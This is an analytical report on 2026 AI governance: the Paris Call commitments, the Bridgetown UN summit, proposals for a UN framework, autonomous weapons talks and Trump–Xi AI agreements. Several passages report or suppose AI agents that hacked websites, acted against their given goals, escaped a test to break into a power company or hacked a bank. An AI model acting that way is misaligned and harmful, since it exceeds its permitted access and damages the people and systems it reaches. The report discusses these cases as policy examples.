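The Canadian and Dutch governments both list nine companies as signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list adds a tenth, Japan's Sakana AI. It may have withdrawn, or a Dutch official may have left it out, so only the other nine are certain. Some reports mention seven companies, the number that took part in the meeting. The Canadian page also names four civil society signatories: Bengio's organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

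Two leading American developers signed the Paris text, but the US government, which has the most authority over them, did not, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. Not signing fits the US rejection of global AI governance in New Delhi. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The company list is also weaker than the one from Seoul, where Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI all made commitments. Several of the Paris companies are not frontier developers in the usual sense. For example, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models.

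### What the signatories promised

The Élysée's version of the declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists three "areas of consensus": the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, and the necessity of rigorous evaluation standards. The Canadian version omits "verification", which changes no commitment because the word appears nowhere else in the declaration. Verification was one of the three functions that the September signatories had wanted an institution to perform, but in the Paris declaration no participant undertakes to carry it out, even though results are described as urgent.

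Three "strategic commitments" follow, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. The promises in them vary widely in strength, and the table sorts them by verb, from firmest to weakest.

| Verb | Who | Promise | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit to ensure | All signatories | Strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise | Those authorities, with independent evaluators |
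| Commit to | Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Nobody named |
| Commit to | Developers | Build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Nobody named |
| Commit to | Policy makers | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Nobody named |
| Commit to, "where appropriate" | Developers | Support testing by qualified independent evaluators | The evaluators, under existing arrangements |
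| Agree to | All signatories | Publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Nobody named |
| Are committed to | Policy makers, researchers and developers | Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Nobody named |
| Are committed to | Policy makers, researchers and developers | Share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems | Nobody named |
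| Are committed to | All signatories | Reinforce technical cooperation | Nobody named |
| Are committed to "working on" | Developers | A clear governance structure with independent oversight | The overseers, once they exist |
| Recognise | Policy makers | The need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Nobody named |
| Recognise | Developers | The importance of continuous risk management, internal testing and protected reporting lines | Nobody named |
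| Recognise | All signatories | The value of aligning how they classify incidents and sharing timely warnings | Nobody named |
| Acknowledge | Developers | The risk when users strip the safeguards from a model | Nobody named |
| Recognise the value of exploring | All signatories | Whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help, and what its scope could be | Nobody named |

None of these promises has a threshold or a deadline, so a company cannot be late with its shutdown mechanism, or a government with its whistleblower channel.

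The first promise sounds the strictest and is the only one that puts a public authority in charge of checking, but it depends on standards that national authorities set or recognise. The promise has no content yet in countries without such standards, and elsewhere companies may already have a legal duty to comply. Taken literally, "national" excludes California's law and the EU's, although the drafters can hardly have meant it to. The wording also leaves each country free to regulate in its own way. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, also stressed after the meeting that states might take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

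The shutdown promise is more specific, and it usefully covers training and internal use as well as products on sale. BetaKit reports it as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong, but the developers promised only to have the means to do so. The Paris signatories mention the Seoul commitments with approval but do not repeat the strongest one, to stop in the extreme case.

The commitment to independent testing has even more qualifications. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could probably keep evaluators out without breaking this commitment. In September the leaders had asked for mandatory testing before release.

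ABC Color reports that policy makers committed themselves to clarifying responsibility for large-scale damage, but in the declaration they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to do so. These frameworks are meant both to protect the people harmed and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development", two aims that legislators could easily find in conflict.

The proposal for an international institution weakened most between the two texts. In September, the leaders asked UN members to explore creating a body with three defined functions. In November, the signatories recognised the value of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, accepting the weaker wording within seven weeks. The most likely reason is that they wanted signatures from companies, and from governments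 such as France, Britain and Japan that had not signed in September. Getting more parties to agree usually means dropping some content, as it did for the climate convention.

### Critics and defenders

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. A year earlier, campaigners had asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. With seven weeks left, the Paris signatories did not propose any or set a later date for doing so. Ministers in Seoul had wanted to develop common limits in 2024, so governments have moved backwards on this point.

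Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement" and that it was what the world needs. But he objected that nobody would follow it up, and said that without regulators "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

The record from Seoul mostly supports Martin-Bariteau, since most of the companies fell short of their own pledge. But that pledge set a deadline, which the Paris text does not, so an outside group could go through the list the next day and say who had failed. He is worried about the missing regulator, but the missing deadline may do as much damage, because it also takes away the easier form of pressure, publicly naming the companies that fail.

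The French presidency's main claim for the text, that it brings together company commitments to an international response "for the first time" (in ABC Color's account), is true only in a narrow sense. Companies had made commitments in Seoul, but in a document separate from the leaders' declaration, whereas in Paris governments and companies signed the same text. That has some value because OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accepted that national authorities should oversee safety standards throughout a model's life, and a legislator can quote that back to them.

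The shared repository is the most practical item. Companies publish test results in whatever form they choose, which makes models hard to compare. A common format would let outsiders see which tests a developer had run and which it had skipped. Global News suggests that the repository could give a clearer picture than the cryptic warnings companies issue about their own models. The signatories did not say who would run it, but they mention the international network of AI safety institutes as a way to make results comparable, so the network would be an obvious host. They also did not say who would decide which findings are too sensitive to publish. If companies decide for themselves, they could withhold the most worrying results.

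Openness to new signatories is a modest advantage. The number of signatory states grew from six to nine within a day, but all three newcomers had been at the meeting. BetaKit doubts how much the commitments can achieve without broader support, especially from the United States and China. Google's signature would partly address that doubt, but more signatures from countries without frontier developers would not.

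The immediate follow-up was mostly national. Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy by mid-October, while researchers there warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. After the Paris meeting, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of the country's G20 presidency in 2027. According to Libnanews, the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable for carrying out the Paris commitments. The declaration does not schedule another meeting.

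## The Bridgetown summit and the search for a UN mandate

On 23 November 2026, two weeks after the Paris meeting, António Guterres gave the opening speech at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. He asked governments for an international framework for managing AI risk, with a deadline, which the Paris signatories had left out. When he announced the summit's closing appeal later that day, he spoke only of beginning discussions.

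### A summit with few leaders

The UN and the government of Barbados jointly organised the one-day meeting, and Guterres chaired it with Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the podcast host Goldberg that the idea came from growing concern about AI models that had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He also cited the General Assembly speeches in September, when speakers from 135 countries mentioned AI, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

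The choice of host was deliberate, as Gill wanted to widen a debate that usually centres on the countries with the most advanced developers. ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026) reports that Guterres made the same point in his opening speech, saying that the most exposed countries should help shape the rules and not merely adapt to decisions made elsewhere.

Bridgetown was hardly a leaders' summit by a strict definition. Mottley spoke in person and Emmanuel Macron sent a video message, but many of the other participants were lower-ranking. The United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI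 Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The two hosts issued the closing statement. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes it as a political appeal with no firm funding pledges. The article adds that it is unclear who will formally join and that there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres presented the statement to reporters as a call "for Member States to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Berliner Zeitung attaches the one-year deadline to this appeal, but the passage dpa-AFX quotes contains no deadline.

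Guterres listed six things the framework should include, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for every country to put these into practice.

The modest result is weak evidence of what governments would have accepted, because nobody asked them to negotiate. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that adopting a treaty or binding rules was never the aim.

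Support for the two autumn texts had grown. Before the summit, Gill counted 32 states behind the Call for Control, up from 20 at its launch, and 17 behind the Paris Call, up from nine. Macron put the Paris figure at 18 in his message. These numbers are still small for the UN, where a resolution needs 97 votes if all 193 members take part.

### The one-year request

In his opening speech, Guterres gave member states a year to jointly develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risk, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He wanted "independent and credible oversight" to back it.

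Gill said that Guterres's framework would be a common structure that each country could use to build its own safety system, with shared terms, comparable evaluations and a way to learn from serious incidents and near misses. Gill also mentioned insurance for the risks that remain. A framework convention is a treaty, but Gill said that this framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres likewise ruled out a single model for all countries, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

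The request has more of the parts of a mandate than the autumn calls did, but several of the most important are missing.

| Part of a mandate | What Guterres and the hosts offered | Who could supply the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body | None | The General Assembly, by creating a committee or giving the task to an existing body |
| Subject | Managing AI risk, with six elements | Already fairly clear, though governments could narrow or widen it |
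| Legal form | A "framework", which Gill says is not a treaty | The General Assembly, which could also leave the question open |
| Participants | All UN members, since the framework is to be "globally inclusive" | The General Assembly, which could also admit companies or researchers as observers |
| Decisions | Nothing on consensus or voting | The General Assembly, or the negotiators at their first session |
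| Deadline | A year in the opening speech, and none in the quoted words of the closing call | The General Assembly |
| Secretariat | None | The Secretary-General could lend staff; a permanent office needs the Assembly's approval |
| Money | A proposed fund of $3 billion for developing countries, and nothing for talks | The UN budget or willing governments |

Guterres cannot fill most of these gaps himself, because the Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can put matters before governments but cannot order them to negotiate. He also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so most of the year he asked for falls in his successor's term. Mediafax reports that he will advise the next Secretary-General to pay particular attention to control of AI. The advice won't be binding, but the successor could keep staff working on the framework while governments decide what to do with it.

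A year is probably enough to negotiate a non-binding text. UN members negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation, in less than a year and adopted it in September 2024. A treaty would normally take longer. The climate committee needed almost seventeen months, even though governments had already done preparatory work, and talks on the high seas treaty took more than five years from the Assembly's mandate in 2017, partly because of the pandemic.

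The demand for independent oversight is hard to meet under a framework that is not a treaty. Without legal authority, overseers can examine only the models that a company or its government lets them. Gill told Goldberg that he wanted more than "just nice words", but he did not explain how an overseer would get into a laboratory if its government refused access.

Macron and Mottley each suggested a way around this problem. Macron argued that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. Mottley wants to be able to switch off a product that Barbados has bought, and to make that a condition of the purchase. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados.

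Neither idea needs a treaty or American consent, but both depend on bargaining power. A company would think hard before giving up the European market, but could easily give up a country of fewer than 300,000 people, so small states would have to agree among themselves to set the condition together. Macron's condition would also be easy to meet, because the promises in the Paris Call have no thresholds or deadlines.

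### Safety for countries without developers

The hosts understood safety more broadly than the leaders who signed the Call for Control. Gill told Goldberg that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories. One of the two roundtables therefore dealt with risk management and the other with access, inclusion and language.

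Good evidence supports this concern. According to Head Topics, Gill cited the *World Development Report 2026*, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung. A safety test in English may therefore miss failures that affect creole speakers at a clinic in Bridgetown.

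Guterres wants a global fund to help close this gap. He had already proposed it in New Delhi in February, when he described the $3 billion target as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). The money would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Nine months later, the hosts' statement still named no donors. The UN-backed network for building AI capacity does exist, with 27 centres in five regions.

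The broader definition probably makes it easier to win votes in the General Assembly, because most UN members use AI that others have built. Some developing countries suspect that safety rules will restrict their access to the technology, so a framework that offered them no help would be unlikely to win a majority. But the broader definition also makes a strict agreement on frontier models harder to reach, since a government could claim to support the framework by funding language tests.

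### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore has come closer than Guterres to suggesting a treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that governments must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, Garekar (2026) compares the idea with the UN climate convention.

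The headline is firmer than the speech, in which Balakrishnan put the convention forward as one option to explore. Singapore and the other signatories had also used "explore" about an international institution five days earlier. But he named a legal form, which was missing from both autumn calls. He also said that the world might need an institution to set common technical standards, and gave the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework at the same session.

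Balakrishnan named three dangers: autonomous systems that escape control, people who use AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. But he thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He added that a durable agreement must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models.

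A framework convention would suit this position because states could join without first agreeing on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. But the hardest obligations would wait for protocols, which might never come or might take years, and AI has changed a great deal in much less time. To be of much use in the short term, a convention would need some duties that apply from the start, such as reporting serious incidents.

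A speech in the General Assembly has no procedural effect. To turn the idea into a mandate, Singapore or another member would have to propose a resolution and win a majority for it. Singapore would be a credible sponsor, since its diplomats presided over the final stages of the talks on the 1982 law of the sea convention and over those on the 2023 high seas treaty.

### What the UN's bodies can decide

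The General Assembly is the most likely source of a mandate. No state has a veto there, and a majority can set up a committee even if powerful members object. In 2019 it set up one to draft a convention on cybercrime, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. The United States voted against but then took part in the talks. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and the United States did not sign it when it opened for signature in October 2025.

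The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a more discouraging precedent. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations, and most of its members adopted a treaty the following July. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. If the Assembly approved a mandate over American and Chinese objections, the resulting AI treaty could similarly leave out most of the leading developers.

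The Assembly has already created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It set them up in August 2025 with a remit that excludes military uses. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the 40-member panel, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel reports on evidence and may not prescribe policy. On the eve of the Bridgetown summit it published a paper on countries' capacity to evaluate AI, but it has no power to start talks on the subject.

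The Dialogue brings governments together with companies and researchers, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion. At the first one, in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI. The Dialogue has widened participation, but it cannot adopt a treaty or impose rules.

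The Dialogue could still prepare for negotiations. For the second Dialogue, in 2027, the Assembly asked the co-chairs to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, a January 2026 proposal from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, suggests a roadmap with annexes, which might make these understandings more specific. One annex would be a common evaluation framework for frontier AI, with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. Regulators and the scientific panel would help develop it.

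Costa Rica has suggested starting with what it calls "minimal viable interoperability", according to a United Nations transcript. Before the 2027 Dialogue, governments would agree on terms, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports, and then work towards recognising each other's tests and audits. This is less ambitious than Singapore's convention, but officials could begin before a convention exists. It would also give negotiators a common vocabulary if governments later wanted a treaty.

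The Security Council, which discussed AI on 23 September, has much stronger powers. It can impose obligations on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it required states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions. The Council is therefore a plausible route only after the United States and China have agreed on what they want.

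Gill called Bridgetown a step in a continuing process and pointed Goldberg to three meetings in 2027. Those three and two in December 2026 are the main meetings for anyone seeking a mandate.

| Meeting | Date | What it could do for a mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G20 summit, Miami | 14–15 December 2026 | Support or discourage one; it cannot instruct the UN |
| General Assembly informal plenary | 15 December 2026 | Let governments discuss one; an informal meeting adopts no resolutions |
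| Second Global Dialogue, New York | May 2027 | Agree common understandings that a later resolution could use |
| AI summit, Switzerland | June 2027 | Announce that participants will propose one at the UN |
| G20 summit, Manchester | December 2027 | Support or discourage one, after Guterres's year has run out |

None of the five can create a UN negotiating committee. The Assembly has to do that by adopting a resolution in a formal meeting. It can do so at almost any point in its session if a member proposes a text and enough others support it.

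### Washington and the G20

The United States, which rejected global AI governance in New Delhi, reportedly plans to ask the G20 in Miami not to create new bodies to oversee AI. At home, Donald Trump has preferred voluntary promises. In September he brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times, relies mainly on self-regulation.

There is a reasonable case against a new body. The UN already has a panel and a Dialogue, and a new agency would struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, because companies and a few national institutes employ most of them. It would also need sensitive information from American companies, and governments hostile to the United States might try to obtain that information. Since Washington already has legal authority over the leading American developers, it may see little benefit in sharing that authority.

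These arguments work better against an inspectorate than against negotiations, because a negotiating committee would not oversee anyone and its members could decide to rely on existing institutions. The case for leaving regulation to national governments is weakest for harm that crosses borders, such as Mottley's example of a hacked bank. Barbados cannot regulate a laboratory in California, and a laboratory's voluntary promise to the American president gives a Barbadian bank customer no legal claim.

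The G20 decides by consensus, so the United States would need the other members to accept its wording. That could be awkward for Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, which all signed the September call for UN members to explore an international institution. Agreeing to rule out new bodies three months later would suggest they had never been strongly attached to the idea. If they refused, the summit's text might leave the point out. Neither outcome would prevent a vote in the General Assembly, though a G20 text against new bodies would give reluctant governments an excuse to abstain.

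American opposition also leaves room for other institutions. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, conclude that the UN's forum is advancing while China hopes to build an alternative structure for AI governance. New international bodies could appear anyway, with little American influence over their design.

### The autonomous weapons talks

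For more than a decade, governments have been discussing in Geneva the narrower question of whether to ban or restrict weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The Bridgetown agenda excluded military AI, but Guterres repeated his support for a ban. He had previously called for a binding treaty by 2026.

The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017, and the members endorsed eleven guiding principles two years later. In 2023 they told the group to draw up elements of an "instrument", which might or might not be binding, and to report to a conference in 2026. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with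 the laws of war and regulating the rest.

Treaty supporters hoped the 2026 conference would lead to negotiations. Instead, shortly before the Bridgetown summit, governments extended the talks to 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung.

The members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that nearly all the others want. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a new treaty, and the members agreed only to continue their discussions. In March 2022, Russia would not accept even the agenda for a week of talks, so the experts had to meet informally. In the General Assembly, by contrast, 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution calling for more consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

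The Geneva group was a body with a set subject, a secretariat and a reporting date, which is more than Guterres secured in Bridgetown. But there was no decision that its work should result in a treaty, and no way to outvote opponents. An AI mandate with the same gaps could lead to years of talks without a treaty. If the General Assembly sets up a committee, its supporters would do well to settle the voting rule at the start, which resolution 45/212 did not do for the climate talks.

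Governments can also leave a forum that is stuck. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions grew frustrated with the same weapons convention and negotiated treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but members of the landmine treaty have still destroyed more than 55 million of their own mines. Most supporters of an AI treaty have no frontier models to give up, so a treaty without the United States and China would depend much more on what its members could demand from foreign companies that want to sell to them.

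## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so an agreement between the two countries could achieve a lot even if no others joined. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Washington they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that in Shenzhen they also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions, but neither government put that in writing. None of the meetings produced a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

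### What each government reported

The White House's list of results from the Beijing meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new joint boards, one for trade and one for investment. It doesn't mention AI. The presidents may still have discussed it, since governments usually list only the subjects on which they have results to report.

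In September both governments included AI in their published outcomes. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese list. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese version appeared in an official readout and a Xinhua report, which Global Times (2026) relayed. The American version comes mainly from broadcast interviews with Trump and Bessent.

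| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington: dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Washington: incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
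| Washington: name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Shenzhen: guardrails | Trump: the two leaders favour at least "minimum guardrails" | No such phrase in Xinhua's report, as Global Times relays it |
| Shenzhen: military use | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved | Nothing in writing |
| Shenzhen: human control in general | Before the meeting, Bessent expected an exchange on keeping "human judgment firmly in command" | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
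| Shenzhen: further work | Before the meeting, Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods | Both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI |

The American and Chinese accounts from September match closely, except on the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" calling the technology super intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. China went on saying "AI". The name matters little, but the White House had announced an agreement that China would only politely acknowledge. That is a good reason to be careful with American claims about Shenzhen that don't appear in Chinese accounts.

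*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump used the phrase "minimum guardrails" in an interview with NBC and added that the two leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo is a news aggregator reporting the interview second-hand, so his exact words are uncertain. Even if the quotation is accurate, it does not seem to require either government to do anything differently. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour, and the presidents also had to discuss trade, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan.

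On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." He also called in the speech for care with the technology's "bad elements" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). His opposition to global regulation is compatible with guardrails if each country sets its own, or if the United States and China agree on them between themselves. That reading would also fit the American plan to ask the G20 not to create new oversight bodies. The two positions are much harder to reconcile if "guardrails" means international rules with someone to enforce them.

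Trump's position had shifted slightly since September, though. Before that month's summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, however, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

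### Humans in military decisions

Bessent described the military agreement on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving it three different scopes: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

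The third version is by far the narrowest. Under it, a commander could approve the start of an operation and let software choose every target afterwards. Bessent also didn't define "major" or "involved", and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved in some sense. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He adds that researchers still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or escalate a war.

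VOA also points out that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, and his account is close to what Xi has said in public, so he probably did not invent it. But in the remarks Xinhua reported, Xi spoke about AI in general and called on the two countries to work together, without mentioning a rule that both had accepted.

Joe Biden and Xi did better on this point in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Their statement covers far fewer decisions than Bessent's version, but a later American or Chinese government can quote the text to the other side, whereas for the Shenzhen agreement it would have to quote a television interview.

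### The dialogue and the incident channel

The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first held as part of those consultations, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Bessent led the September session.

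Trump and Xi spend most of their time together on tariffs, minerals and investment. Discussing AI at the same meetings gives the AI dialogue senior attention and a regular place on the calendar, which technical talks between ministries often lack. It also makes it easy to trade an AI safety measure for a tariff cut, or to suspend the AI talks when the trade talks go badly.

The two governments later set the next exchange for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, which also reported that preparations were under way through the trade mechanism. That date fits the Chinese wording, "in November", but fits the American wording, "by November", only if that phrase includes the whole month. The Korea Times had taken the American phrase to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, eight days earlier.

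The dialogue has a subject, two leaders and a date for its next session, but the presidents asked the participants only to "exchange views", so they do not have to produce a text, binding or otherwise. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release. Such a comparison would be useful because negotiators can't agree on a limit until they agree on how to measure it, but Bessent did not present it as preparation for a treaty.

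The presidents gave trade a firmer structure. They chartered the Board of Trade in May and put it into operation in September, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The board is responsible for managing trade in non-sensitive goods, and it has already reached consensus on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of them in each direction. Officials can measure its progress by checking whether tariffs have come down, but they have no similar test for whether two governments have exchanged enough views.

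The incident channel is the more practical of the two AI outcomes. Suppose an AI agent from an American company escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States and might reasonably suspect the American government. If American officials could quickly explain that it was an accident and tell them which systems the agent had reached and how to shut it out, China would be less likely to retaliate, and its engineers could limit the damage. The same would apply if a Chinese model broke into American systems. Bessent wants the dialogue as a whole to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

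So far the channel is mostly an intention. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

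Governments have worked out such details quickly before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by that September they had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a state to report an accident whose radioactive release could affect safety in another country, and to give the accident's time, location and nature. Each state also names a contact point that can receive messages at any hour. An AI version would need an equivalent threshold for reporting, which is harder to write because software has no radiation level to measure. Governments would also have to rely on companies to report incidents to them promptly.

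A channel also helps only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. In September 2026, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel, and it is unclear whether officials would use the AI channel or the military one if a military AI system failed.

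Even a channel that worked perfectly would help only after something had gone wrong. It would not require companies to test their models, or require governments to stop dangerous ones.

### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Export controls on chips have mainly restricted where the hardware goes, so a Chinese company can get around them by renting computing power in a third country and training models there over the internet. The new rule covers chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

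Bessent told CNBC that China could still buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence. He said there had been few orders because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". If so, renting computing power was probably one of the better ways for them to use the most advanced American hardware, and losing it would hurt them more than the few H200 orders suggest.

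China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths and other minerals that American industry depends on. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November.

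The argument that the rule limited the Shenzhen outcome rests mainly on timing. The rule created a new dispute days before the meeting, and the leaders then announced no major breakthrough. Dealing with the dispute probably also took up attention. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, and that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls.

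But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted at the time that the September summit, seven weeks before the rule, had also ended without a major breakthrough. Bessent's speech of 10 November, six days before the rule, promised only an exchange of methods and further work on the dialogue and the channel. Trump had opposed new limits on AI since at least September because he wanted to preserve the American lead, a reason unrelated to the rule.

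China also did not act as if it were withholding cooperation on AI in protest. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout. Preparations for the 27 November session continued after the rule. China has openly linked such issues before. In July 2024 it suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

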